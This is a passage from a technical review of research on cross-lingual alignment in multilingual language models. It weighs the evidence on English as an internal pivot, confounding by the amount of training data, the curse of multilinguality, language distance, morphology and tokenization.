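Suppose a model translates from Swahili into Korean. If it converts Swahili directly into Korean, the quality should depend on how well those two languages are aligned. If it works through English internally, the alignment of each with English should matter more. To find out, Al Ali and colleagues needed a measure of quality that is comparable across target languages. The usual measure counts matching strings of characters and gives lower scores to Chinese, where each character contains more information. They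 instead measured how much the source sentence raises the probability that the model assigns to its translation:

log [p(translation, given the source) / p(translation)]

They then searched for the mix of three alignment scores (source with English, English with target, and source with target) that correlated best with quality. The best mixes had correlations of 0.68 to 0.91, and the direct source–target score made up at most 12% of any of them. For seven pairs of closely related languages, such as Czech and Slovak, the direct score instead made up at least 84%, but that part of the study had only 14 data points, one for each direction of each pair.

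Al Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that models use English as a pivot except where direct translation is easy. But they also found that a language well aligned with English is usually well aligned with other languages, so alignment with English might just be a good measure of how well the model has learned each language. To translate Swahili into Korean, a model needs to understand Swahili and write Korean, so the two languages' alignment with English would then predict translation quality even if English played no part.

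Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, studied in-context learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the model receives no further training. They put four examples in one language and the question in another, and tested the combinations of 18 languages on seven tasks and six small models. They measured alignment with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among sentences in one language with the pattern among their translations. Alignment between the two languages had a substantially stronger relationship with accuracy than their similarity in syntax, ancestry or sounds, which had little or no relationship with it in most cases. The strength of the relationship between alignment and accuracy varied by task and model.

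This is good evidence that alignment is more than a proxy for linguistic similarity, but weaker evidence that alignment causes higher accuracy, because accuracy depended heavily on the language of the question. Models did best on English questions regardless of the language of the examples, and English may also be well aligned with most other languages.

The same issue affects another result from Philippy and colleagues, who found that the languages in which models answer best, such as English, are among the worst languages for the examples, with a correlation of −0.93. But they rated each language as a source of examples by the average score on questions in all the *other* languages. The rating for English therefore leaves out the easy English questions, while the rating for Telugu includes them. This method would produce a correlation of −1 even if the language of the examples made no difference.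 Their finding that examples in the question's own language were best in only about 24% of cases doesn't have this problem.

### Chosen scores and extreme languages

Al Ali and colleagues' main comparison covers 27 ways of scoring alignment with English. For each model, the best of the 27 had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.98 with accuracy at sorting texts by topic, and 0.70 to 0.97 with reading comprehension on Belebele. Reporting only the best of 27 scores inflates these correlations, because a score can come out on top partly by chance.

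They recommend one combination for future work, neuron-wise correlation with position-weighted averages. For a fairer comparison, the table uses their detailed results to compare it with the best and worst of the 27 combinations in the three base models.

| Model and task | Best score | Recommended score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, topics | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3, topics | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
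| Ministral 3, topics | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3, reading | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3, reading | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Ministral 3, reading | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.53 |

The recommended score does almost as well as the best one on reading comprehension, but clearly worse on the topic task. On that task with Qwen3, the best score has a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy, so it accounts for two thirds of the variation between languages (0.82 squared). The recommended score accounts for less than a third. Chance can't explain the whole relationship, because if all 27 scores were random numbers, the best of them would have a correlation of only about 0.3 over 44 languages. The worst scores are often raw cosines or a score based on the tokenizer alone, which a later section covers.

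A single extreme language can also produce a high correlation. If 43 languages show no relationship between alignment and accuracy, adding one that is ten standard deviations below the average on both raises the correlation from 0 to 0.69. Ministral 3, which has the highest correlations in the table, has an outlier of this kind in Amharic. Its scores on both tests were lowest in that language, and its topic scores there were around 20 out of 100, far below its typical score. Its translations into Amharic and Khmer were also very poor. Its high correlations may therefore reflect a gap between the languages it supports and one or two it doesn't, more than a steady relationship across all 44. A rank correlation would be less sensitive to such outliers because it ignores how far apart the languages are.

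A single extreme language is less likely to distort the correlation in the MEXA results on Belebele, because they cover more than a hundred languages, many with low scores, and accuracy can't fall far below the 25% expected from guessing.

Shared material may also inflate the correlations. Al Ali and colleagues acknowledge that their alignment scores and both tests draw on text from the same domain. Kargaran and colleagues' results are reassuring, since they measured alignment using Bible verses, which have little in common with science questions, and still found a correlation of 0.90. But m-ARC and m-MMLU are machine translations of English tests, and the translations are probably worst in low-resource languages. This would lower accuracy in the same languages that have weak alignment and make the relationship look stronger than it is.

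The correlation also depends on the task. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) examined LaBSE, a model that Google built to represent translations similarly. Cosine similarity correlated strongly in every layer with LaBSE's accuracy at classifying topics, but its correlation with accuracy on XCOPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects, was weak and statistically insignificant.

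### Controlling for the amount of training text

The most serious doubt is that data volume, which is related to both alignment and accuracy, could explain the correlation between them. *Language Ranker* (2024) compared languages' similarity to English in Llama 2 with their share of its training text. German, with 0.17% of the text, had a similarity of 0.72, while Urdu and Kannada, with 0.01% or less, had 0.28 and 0.24. These are raw cosine similarities, so the exact values mean little, but later work also finds that languages with more training text tend to be more similar to English.

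More text can even improve alignment between models that share no training. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) trained separate models on nine languages and compared their hidden states for the same sentences. Similarity between the models, measured with CKA, rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language. Each model was trained on only one language, so no knowledge could pass between languages. Some alignment therefore only reflects how well a model has learned a language, which is consistent with the confounder account.

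Accuracy also correlates with the amount of text available in a language. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested three models on the grammar and other features of languages. Of eight predictors of accuracy, the size of a language's Wikipedia was the strongest in all three models, and similarity to English was secondary. *ALEE* (2026) tested models that turn sentences into lists of numbers, and found rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.73 between their accuracy in a language and the amount of text in that language in CC-100, a common training corpus.

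A partial correlation estimates the relationship between two things with a third held constant. Let r be the correlation between alignment and accuracy, a the correlation between data volume and alignment, and b the correlation between data volume and accuracy. The partial correlation is:

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

A correlation of 0.90 between alignment and accuracy could remain strong or disappear after controlling for data volume. If alignment and accuracy each correlate with data volume at 0.80, the partial correlation is 0.26 / 0.36, or 0.72, so among languages with equal amounts of text, those with better alignment would still tend to have higher accuracy. If each correlates with data volume at 0.95, the partial correlation is slightly below zero, and data volume accounts for the whole relationship.

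The calculation also requires a good measure of data volume, and the sizes of Wikipedia and web archives are only proxies. If the measure is poor, some of the effect of data volume remains in the partial correlation and looks like an effect of alignment.

Uppadhyay and colleagues come closest to this kind of control. Their statistical model predicts accuracy from several factors at once, including a language's similarity to English inside the language model, its resource class, its typological distance and its number of tokens per word. Of these, only similarity to English had a clearly positive effect on both language understanding and reasoning. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with a rise of 6.5 points in understanding and 9.4 in reasoning. Resource class had a smaller effect on reasoning of 3.7 points, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 7.

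These figures count against the idea that alignment is only a proxy for data volume, but they don't rule it out. A resource class groups languages with very different amounts of text. The statistical model also gives each language its own baseline, so it relies partly on differences between language models in the same language. A language model trained on more Swahili text would probably align Swahili better and also answer better in it. Resource class can't account for this because it is the same for every language model.

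*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) offers some evidence that alignment isn't just a by-product of how well a model has learned a language. Giving a language a larger share of the tokenizer's vocabulary improved alignment, and about three quarters of that effect remained among models that predicted text equally well.

Another option is to compare cases within a single language, where the data volume is the same or nearly so. Early results are mixed. When Gaschi and colleagues trained the same model several times with different random seeds, the runs with better alignment in a given language did not reliably transfer better. On a name-finding task, French alignment ranged from about 0.05 to 0.5 across models and seeds, but performance always fell by 0 to 10% from English to French. French may be too easy for alignment to matter, since names often look the same in both languages.

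Wilie and colleagues found stronger support for the alignment explanation when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics problems. Ordinary training disrupted alignment in the early layers, and the model then solved 6.0% of problems in Swahili and 2.4% in Telugu. When they kept the first 12 layers unchanged, alignment survived and the scores were 18.0% and 16.4%. Both versions had seen the same Swahili and Telugu text, so data volume can't explain the difference. But they also kept the components that turn hidden states back into words unchanged, and restricting training this much may have prevented other damage besides the loss of alignment. Ravisankar and colleagues compare individual questions within the same language, and then change the hidden states directly.

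## Training experiments on data scarcity, language distance and model capacity

Researchers can test what makes alignment weak by comparing models that differ only in the suspected cause. If Swahili aligns poorly with English because there is little Swahili text, training on equal amounts of text in both languages should largely fix the problem. If the cause is the distance between the two languages, or the number of languages that share one model, more text won't be enough.

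### Separate models with equal amounts of text

The Goldfish models are small language models for 350 languages, each trained on text in a single language. There are versions trained on 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 MB of text, adjusted for how many bytes each language needs for the same content. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues ran translated sentences through the 1,000 MB models for nine languages, including English, French, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and compared the hidden states. The models share a design but no vocabulary, parameters or training text.

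Cosine similarity between states is useless here, because the 700th number in the English model's hidden state has no connection with the 700th number in the French model's. CKA avoids this problem because it only compares how the sentences relate to each other within each model. Let xᵢ be the English state for sentence i, minus the average English state. The researchers compute Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ for every pair of English sentences, and Lᵢⱼ in the same way for the translations. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables of numbers:

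CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Suppose each state were a single number, and the English model produced 2, −1 and −1 for the sentences about the heart, the pancreas and the liver. If a Swahili model produced −4, 2 and 2 for the translations, CKA would be 1, because the numbers have changed sign and doubled but the heart is still the odd one out. If we mispaired the sentences so that the Swahili numbers were 2, −4 and 2, CKA would fall to 0.25. CKA can't go below zero, so random pairings score above zero on average, and a CKA value means little without a control.

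Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated every comparison with the sentences of one language in random order. Across the 36 language pairs, CKA in the last layer averaged 0.78 for true translations and 0.17 for shuffled ones. Five larger models from different research groups, each with about a billion parameters, gave 0.71 and 0.18, so the result doesn't depend on the shared Goldfish design.

They then paired English with four languages that they class as low-resource. French and Chinese are there for comparison.

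| Language paired with English | Layer | True translations | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | last | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Chinese | last | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Tagalog | middle | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Swahili | middle | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Uzbek | middle | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Amharic | middle | 0.81 | 0.41 |

With 1,000 MB of training data each, Tagalog, Swahili and Uzbek align with English almost as well as French does, and about as well as Chinese. Results at the last layer are similar. The difference between the scores for true and shuffled translations was 0.39 to 0.58 for these three languages and Amharic, compared with 0.62 for French and 0.59 for Chinese. The evidence of alignment is weakest for Amharic, because its high score on shuffled translations means that less of its 0.81 score can come from shared meaning.

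Stray English in the training text is a possible explanation, since about 1.5% of the lines in the Swahili corpus were English. At that rate, the Swahili model would have been trained on around 15 MB of English, three times the total training text of the smallest Goldfish models. But only about 0.2% of the Uzbek corpus was English, and Uzbek aligned nearly as well.

The amount of text clearly matters. As the previous section mentioned, CKA rose at every step from 5 to 1,000 MB. The models trained on 100 and 1,000 MB have about three times as many parameters as those trained on 5 and 10 MB, which may account for part of the rise between 10 and 100 MB. It can't account for the rises from 5 to 10 MB and from 100 to 1,000 MB, where the models were the same size.

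CKA shows that two models arrange sentences similarly, but it doesn't provide a way to convert one model's states into the other's. Zhou and colleagues looked for a rotation that would do this for each pair of languages, using about 4,000 translated sentences. On held-out sentences, the rotated state was closest to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. More flexible conversions did worse, at about 81%. The models seem to have learned roughly the same arrangement of sentences, but rotated relative to each other.

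Finally, Zhou and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the German model could use rotated states from the English model. For example, they gave the English model "The capital of France is", copied its states at the word *France*, rotated them, and put them into the German model in place of its states for another country. In 85% of 870 combinations, the German model then gave a higher probability to the capital of the country in the English prompt. Copying states from the German model itself succeeded 98% of the time, and random noise about half the time. For French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, the rotated states succeeded in at least 66% of cases. This is a lenient test, because any increase in probability counts, even if the model's answer stays the same. They didn't try the rotation or the patching on any of the four low-resource languages.

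### Alignment without shared knowledge

These results suggest that nothing about Swahili or Uzbek prevents a model from representing meaning much as an English model does. This supports the first step of both the mediator and confounder accounts, that scarce text leads to weak alignment.

Alignment between separate models also fits the confounder account, because it mostly reflects how well each model has learned its own language (see the previous section). This doesn't rule out the mediator account, because we can't tell from separate models whether a shared model would use good alignment.

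Most low-resource languages don't have 1,000 MB of text. Wolof and Luganda have no more than about a tenth of that, so the results apply mainly to languages with about as much text as Swahili. The Goldfish models have at most 125 million parameters. Zhou and colleagues expect the same pattern in models with 7 billion or more but haven't tested it.

The biggest difference is that CKA ignores rotation. In a multilingual model, the later layers apply the same operations to every language, so a Swahili state has to be in the right place already. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, found that ordinary training may not put it there. They trained models on two copies of English that had the same words and grammar but separate tokens, so that *heart* in one copy had no built-in connection with *heart* in the other. They mixed invented facts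 into the text, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each copy. They then estimated how much each mention helped:

accuracy in copy 1 = α + β₁ × (mentions in copy 1) + β₂ × (mentions in copy 2)

The ratio β₂/β₁ is the value of a mention in the other copy. It would be 100% if the model shared knowledge perfectly and 0% if it shared none. Gaber and colleagues measured −2.6% in a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% in one with 7 billion, and they treat both as zero. The model had not aligned the two copies, but they were *alignable*, like the Goldfish models. The starting numbers for the two sets of tokens had a similar structure, and a linear conversion could largely line them up.

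Results for real languages were little better. With equal amounts of English and Arabic, the smaller model scored 0.9%, meaning that a thousand English mentions of a fact helped in Arabic about as much as nine Arabic mentions. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.9%. The strongest current models answer exam questions almost as well in Yoruba as in English, so much more knowledge must transfer between languages in those models. Larger scale or later stages of training may explain the difference.

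Scarcity doesn't always weaken alignment, either. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues also used two copies of English in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024). When each copy made up half of the text, equivalent tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.02. When one copy made up 90%, the similarity rose to 0.28, and the hidden states became more similar too. The rare copy benefited from this imbalance. The model predicted it as well as a model trained on that copy alone would have with twice as much text.

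The model still predicted the rare copy worse than it had when that copy made up half of the text, with a perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) of 32.8 instead of 26.1. The copy with less text was better aligned but worse predicted, so weak alignment can't have caused the decline. However, two copies of one language are an extreme case, and when Schäfer and colleagues tested English and French, the effect of imbalance was inconclusive.

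*Alignment without Transfer* provides similar evidence from real languages. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu trained billion-parameter models on equal amounts of English and one other language, and compared each with a model trained on the same amount of the other language alone. Improving the tokenizer raised alignment, as the previous section described, but did not clearly change the effect of adding English. With each of the four tokenizers, adding English made predictions in the other language 0.2% to 0.7% worse on average. The experiment tested text prediction in general, so it could miss a benefit for factual questions. The researchers did find that the better tokenizer led the model to store facts in neurons that both languages used.

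### How many languages fit in one model

A Goldfish model uses all its parameters for one language, while a multilingual model divides a fixed number among several. Adding languages to a multilingual model at first helps those with little text, but past a certain point it makes performance worse in every language. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. If the effect is strong, Swahili might align poorly because the model has too little capacity as well as too little Swahili text.

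Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured the effect with 774 training runs on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted a scaling law, which is a formula that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even in a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. N is the number of parameters, and D is the effective amount of text. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs. ATLAS calculates D in a new way. For Swahili, D is the amount of Swahili text, plus the text in up to three other languages, each weighted by how much it helps, plus the remaining text multiplied by a single weight. If the weight for English were 0.1, ten English tokens would be worth one Swahili token. Text counts for less each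 time it is repeated, which matters because developers often train a model on the same Swahili pages many times.

The ATLAS formula explained 82% of the variation in loss for language mixtures it had not been fitted to. Earlier formulas explained 61% to 70%, and ATLAS explained only 66% without its separate weights for individual languages. How well a model learns Swahili therefore depends on the other languages in the mixture as well as the total amount of text.

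To measure the curse of multilinguality, Longpre and colleagues added the number of languages, K, to the formula:

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11/N^α + B × K^−0.04/D^β

L∞ is again the error that can't be removed, and D is the amount of text in the language of interest. The positive exponent, 0.11, means that extra languages use up capacity. The negative one, −0.04, means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the model learns something useful from the others. To go from 10 languages to 40 without performing worse in any of them, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. The curse is real but fairly mild, at least if every language gets an equal share of the text and none runs out of text.

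Alignment itself may need very little capacity. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, proved that the number of dimensions needed for perfect alignment grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. By "perfect" they mean that three conditions hold:

- Within each language, concepts have the same order of similarity. If *heart* is closer to *liver* than to *bicycle* in English, the same is true of the Swahili words.
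- A word is closer to its translation than to any word for a different concept, in any language.
- No two words have exactly the same representation, and a minimum distance separates them however many languages there are.

The proof starts from a list of numbers z for each concept, which is the same in all languages. It then adds a short list u that identifies the language, like a label. If both lists have length 1, the cosine similarity between concept c in language ℓ and concept d in language m is the average of two cosines:

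[cos(z_c, z_d) + cos(u_ℓ, u_m)] / 2

Suppose *heart* and *liver* have a similarity of 0.6 as concepts, and the labels for English and Swahili have a similarity of 0.8. Then *heart* and its translation *moyo* score (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9, while *heart* and *liver* score (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8. The translation is closer, as the second condition requires. The first condition also holds, because words in the same language share a label, so the label adds the same amount to every comparison within a language.

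Each language needs a distinct label, but the labels must be fairly similar, or translations would end up too far apart. The number of such labels that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions could be enough for 7,000 languages, roughly all those in the world. Hidden states often have thousands of dimensions. The number of dimensions needed can't grow more slowly than logarithmically, because the 7,000 versions of *heart* must stay a minimum distance apart.

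The theorem shows that a good arrangement exists, but training might not find it. The theorem also assumes that all languages have the same concepts, and it considers only the number of dimensions. A real model also needs parameters to store each language's words and grammar, which is probably why the capacity needed in ATLAS is greater than the theorem alone would suggest.

Bafna and colleagues also trained small models on up to 100 languages under eight different conditions. In four of them, both alignment and the structure within each language deteriorated as they added languages. In the other four, at least one measure stayed stable or improved, generally because the languages they tested kept plenty of text. For example, if a fixed total of 500 million tokens is split equally, going from 10 languages to 100 cuts each language's text from 50 million tokens to 5 million. Some of the deterioration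 that seems to come from limited model capacity may therefore come from having too little text in each language.

### Language distance and the amount of text

Languages that differ more from English also tend to have less text. Many of the languages with the most text are European and have a similar grammar to English, while most languages of Africa, the Pacific and the Americas have neither much text nor a similar grammar. If a model aligns Zulu poorly, either its distance from English or its lack of text could be responsible. If distance from English and the amount of text had a correlation of −0.9 across languages, only 19% of the variation in distance (1 − 0.9²) would be independent of the amount of text, and any estimate of the separate effect of distance would depend on that 19%. The most informative languages are the exceptions, such as Japanese, which is distant from English but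 has plenty of text, and Afrikaans, which is close but has much less.

The Goldfish models avoid this problem because they were all trained on the same amount of text. Across the 36 language pairs, CKA correlated most strongly with the difference in sentence structure (rank correlation −0.64). The correlations were weaker for geographic distance (−0.44), how badly the models predicted text (−0.43) and how distantly the languages were related (−0.37). Differences in the languages' sounds had no significant correlation with CKA.

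This comparison shows that language distance matters when the amount of training text is equal, but not that it matters more than the amount of text, which never varied. The 36 pairs also come from only nine languages, so they amount to far fewer than 36 independent observations. The effect may not be large, either. Tagalog is unrelated to English, but its CKA with English was 0.84, close to the 0.86 for French.

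ATLAS makes a much larger comparison, a 38 by 38 table of how much each language helps or harms each of the others. Longpre and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on one language, such as Swahili, for 42 billion tokens. They then trained another on equal parts Swahili and a second language until it predicted Swahili as well as the first model. If this training takes 84 billion tokens, half of them Swahili, the second language made no difference and the score is 0. If it takes 63 billion, the score is 0.5, and if it takes 105 billion, the score is −0.5. They measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest from other training results.

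English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main results. Languages helped each other more when they shared a family or a script. But even pairs with the same script had an average score of −0.23, so most languages slowed each other down. Help was also often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost uncorrelated with how much B helped A (−0.11). Distance can't explain that, since it is the same in both directions.

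Two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether language distance or data scarcity matters more. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied grammar in four models and 15 languages. They searched the hidden state for a single direction that controls whether the model continues a phrase like "The man near the cabinet" with *is* or *are*. They then changed the hidden state along that direction in an Italian sentence and checked whether the verb changed from singular to plural. They did the same for pronouns and for a type of embedded question.

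Directions found in one language often worked in others, and they worked better the more similar the two languages were. This held for all three constructions and at every sentence position the researchers tested. How well a language's directions transferred overall correlated more strongly with how typical its grammar was of the whole group than with its amount of training text. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.23 for subject–verb agreement, and 0.75 and 0.20 for the embedded questions.

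For pronouns, however, they were 0.85 and 0.72, so the amount of text may matter there as well. The data comparison covers only one model and 7 to 13 languages, and with seven languages even a correlation of 0.7 is not statistically significant. Boguraev and colleagues call these results suggestive. Most of the languages, such as French, Russian and Japanese, are also well-resourced, and the models handled nearly all the test sentences correctly. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a model has barely learned a language.

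Goworek and Dubossarsky (2025), in *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense*, found that the amount of data mattered more, but they studied word meanings. A model had to decide, for example, whether *date* has the same sense in "The couple went for a date last night" and "He marked this date on my calendar". They trained models on this task in one language and tested them in others. For most of their datasets, accuracy correlated strongly with how much text in the test language the model had originally been trained on. It correlated less strongly and less consistently with how similar the two languages were in sentence structure. This similarity was also highly correlated with the amount of text, so the study could not fully separate their effects.

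To test whether English is simply easier, they used MuRIL, a model that Google trained on English and 16 Indian languages. If English were easier, MuRIL should do best in English, but it did best in Hindi, even after training on the task in French or German. However, MuRIL's training data contained less Hindi text than English. Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the related Indian languages compensated for this, so the result could support an effect of language similarity as much as an effect of data quantity.

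Both studies may be right about their own tasks. Subject-verb agreement depends on sentence structure, so a model can reuse more of what it has learned when languages have similar structures. The senses of a word vary from language to language (Hindi *til* means both a mole on the skin and a sesame seed), and a model can learn them only from text in that language. The insulin example from the first section is closer to learning word senses, because the model needs to connect a rare Swahili noun with the right concept. For factual questions, the amount of text is therefore probably more important than structural similarity.

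*Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) predicts transfer from grammar alone, using 387 features from databases of the world's languages. It covers 24 of the languages in ATLAS. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.705 with the ATLAS scores when one language was left out at a time. A model that instead used script, language family, region and the size of each language's Wikipedia reached 0.62, but with so few languages the difference could be chance.

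This result weakens under stricter tests. When Harmsen and colleagues chose the model's settings without using the left-out language, the correlation fell to 0.58. When both languages in a pair were new to the model, it was about 0.41. A simple measure of language similarity had a correlation of only 0.04 with the ATLAS scores. The model may therefore have learned which kinds of language tend to help others or benefit from them, and little about the effect of distance between the two languages in a pair.

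They also tried to remove the influence of resources, script, ancestry and geography from the scores. English was then no longer the most helpful language. Marathi and Filipino ranked highest, although the exact order changed in a repeat of the analysis. English may help other languages so much mainly because good English text is so plentiful, and not because its grammar is especially easy to transfer.

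## Evidence on morphology, script and tokenization

A language's morphology or script could make it hard for a model even with plenty of training text. Both affect the tokens the model receives, and poor tokenization could cause errors directly or by weakening cross-lingual alignment.

### How tokenizers cut a Turkish word

Turkish is an agglutinative language, so it tends to use a separate ending for each piece of grammatical information. In a fusional language, one ending often carries several pieces. Linguists usually class English as fusional. For example, the *-s* in "she pumps" marks the present tense, the third person and the singular at once. The difference is one of degree, and many languages do both.

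The table compares the Turkish word *arabaları* with the matching English phrase. The tokens are invented examples of what a tokenizer trained mostly on English text might produce.

| | Meaningful parts | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English: *the cars* | *the* + *car* + *-s* (plural) | *the*, *cars* |
| Turkish: *arabaları* | *araba* (car) + *-lar* (plural) + *-ı* (direct object) | *ar*, *abal*, *ar*, *ı* |

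As with *husukuma* in the first section, the tokenizer has to split the rarer word into short strings, none of which means "car" or "plural".

*MoTo* (Altıntaş and Raffel, 2026) describes a rule, used by many tokenizers, that separates the *'d* in English contractions such as "I'd". In the Turkish word *Türkiye'de* ("in Turkey"), the same rule produces *Türkiye*, *'d* and *e*, which splits the ending *-de* ("in"). More Turkish text would not fix this, because the rule applies before the tokenizer learns which strings to keep together.

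### Three explanations for a gap between language types

In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024), Arnett and Bergen analyzed 1,989 small monolingual models covering 252 languages. They confirmed that models for agglutinative languages predicted text worse than models for fusional ones, even after controlling for model size and the number of training tokens. Weak alignment with English can't explain this gap, because each model handles only one language.

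They then tested three possible explanations:

- Tokenizers cut agglutinative words in the wrong places, so that tokens don't match the meaningful parts.
- Tokenizers are less efficient in these languages. They need more tokens for the same text or use their vocabulary unevenly.
- Models for these languages receive less content in training than the size of their training data suggests.

To test the first explanation, Arnett and Bergen created MorphScore and built test sets for it in 22 languages, half of them agglutinative. A tokenizer gets 1 point for a word if it cuts at a chosen boundary between two meaningful parts and 0 if it doesn't. Words left whole are excluded, and MorphScore is the average over the rest. Tokenizers averaged 66.3% for the agglutinative languages and 53.3% for the fusional ones, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. MorphScore also had no significant relationship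 with how well the models predicted text.

The evidence that tokenization efficiency affects performance was also weak. Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same content, but the number of tokens did not correlate with performance. A measure of how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary explained about 3% of the variation in performance, while the type of language explained 10%.

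The third explanation depends on the byte premium, the number of bytes a language needs for a text divided by the number that English needs for the same content:

byte premium = bytes in the language / bytes in English

"The heart pumps blood" takes 21 bytes, one per character. The Russian translation, "Сердце качает кровь", has only 19 characters but takes 36 bytes, because each Cyrillic letter takes two. The byte premium, which is the ratio of the two sizes, is therefore about 1.7 for this sentence. If that ratio held for Russian in general, 10 MB of Russian text would contain only as much content as 5.8 MB of English. Researchers calculate real byte premiums from much larger translated texts, and the highest are around 5.

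The training sets of the Goldfish models described in the previous section correct for the byte premium. Arnett and Bergen compared these models in 154 languages and found an average perplexity of 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones (lower is better). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that unequal amounts of data explain most of the original gap, and that no language is harder to learn because of its morphology.

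### Objections to these tests

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, argue that none of the three tests supports a firm conclusion. MorphScore checks only the boundary between the stem of a word and what follows, which matters most for languages that stack several endings:

| Cut | Correct boundaries found | MorphScore |
|---|---|---|
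| *araba* / *lar* / *ı* | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| *araba* / *ları* | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| *arabalar* / *ı* | 1 of 2 | 0 |

MorphScore also doesn't penalize unnecessary cuts, so a tokenizer that splits *gathered* into eight single letters gets a perfect score. Poelman and colleagues tested the Goldfish tokenizers on words with at least three parts in 13 languages. In ten of them, the tokenizer found a larger share of stem boundaries than of other boundaries. In Hungarian, for example, it found 71% of stem boundaries and 44% of the others. When they counted every boundary and penalized unnecessary cuts, neither type of language consistently scored higher.

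Their objection to the efficiency test applies to all three, because it is about comparing perplexity between languages. For example, a Spanish model might have a perplexity of 20 on "Sabe jugar al ajedrez", while an English model might have 22 on "Do you know how to play chess" and 18 on "Can you play chess". Both English sentences are correct translations, so which model looks better depends on which one is used.

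The byte-premium test does not isolate the effect of correcting for bytes, because the Goldfish models also differ from the earlier ones in their tokenizers, vocabulary size, training text and languages. Only three languages appear in all three tests. The p-value is also poor evidence that the gap has closed, since a difference this large would appear by chance only about once in 13 repetitions if there were no real gap. The remaining gap in perplexity is about 8%, and a few extreme values influence it.

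Poelman and colleagues also question whether the correction shows that morphology doesn't matter. A language's byte premium depends partly on the length of its words, so adjusting for it may compensate for morphology. They propose, but did not run, a cleaner test in which researchers train two models per language that are identical except that one has 10 MB of text and the other has 10 MB multiplied by the byte premium.

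Instead, they suggest a different reason why agglutinative languages might be hard. The Finnish token *kirj* can continue as *kirja* (book), *kirje* (letter) or *kirjoittaa* (to write), and a model has to choose between the options. Poelman and colleagues therefore count how many different tokens occur next to each token within words. They also measure how evenly these neighbours are distributed:

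evenness = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ N

Here pᵢ is the share of cases in which neighbour i occurs, and N is the largest possible number of different neighbours. If a token occurs eight times and four different tokens follow it twice each, evenness is 0.67. If one token follows it seven times and another once, evenness is 0.18, and the next token is easy to guess. The table gives averages for some of the 21 languages measured in speeches from the European Parliament.

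| Language | Type | Different neighbours | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | fusional | 2.1 | 0.16 |
| German | fusional | 4.0 | 0.26 |
| Lithuanian | fusional | 6.3 | 0.34 |
| Estonian | agglutinative | 6.3 | 0.40 |
| Finnish | agglutinative | 7.1 | 0.37 |

On Poelman and colleagues' measure of morphology, Lithuanian is much closer to Estonian than to English, so sorting languages into two types hides a lot of variation. But they did not test whether models do worse in languages that score higher. It is therefore unclear whether morphology itself makes text harder to predict or is mostly a proxy for how much content the models were trained on.

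### Tokenization as a cause of weak alignment

If a tokenizer keeps the Swahili word *moyo* whole, the token occurs in similar contexts to *heart*, so a model can learn similar representations for the two. A fragment of *husukuma* such as *uk* also appears in unrelated words, and no English token corresponds to it.

A simple way to judge how well a tokenizer connects two languages is to compare how often each token occurs in both. But Hindi and Urdu, whose speakers can understand each other, would look almost unrelated on this measure because they use different scripts. *Beyond Literal Token Overlap* (Hämmerl, Limisiewicz et al., 2025) proposes token alignability instead. A program from older machine-translation research estimates which tokens in a sentence and its translation correspond to each other. The score reflects the probabilities the program assigns to these links, so the Swahili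 *moyo* and English *heart* can count as a good match without sharing a letter.

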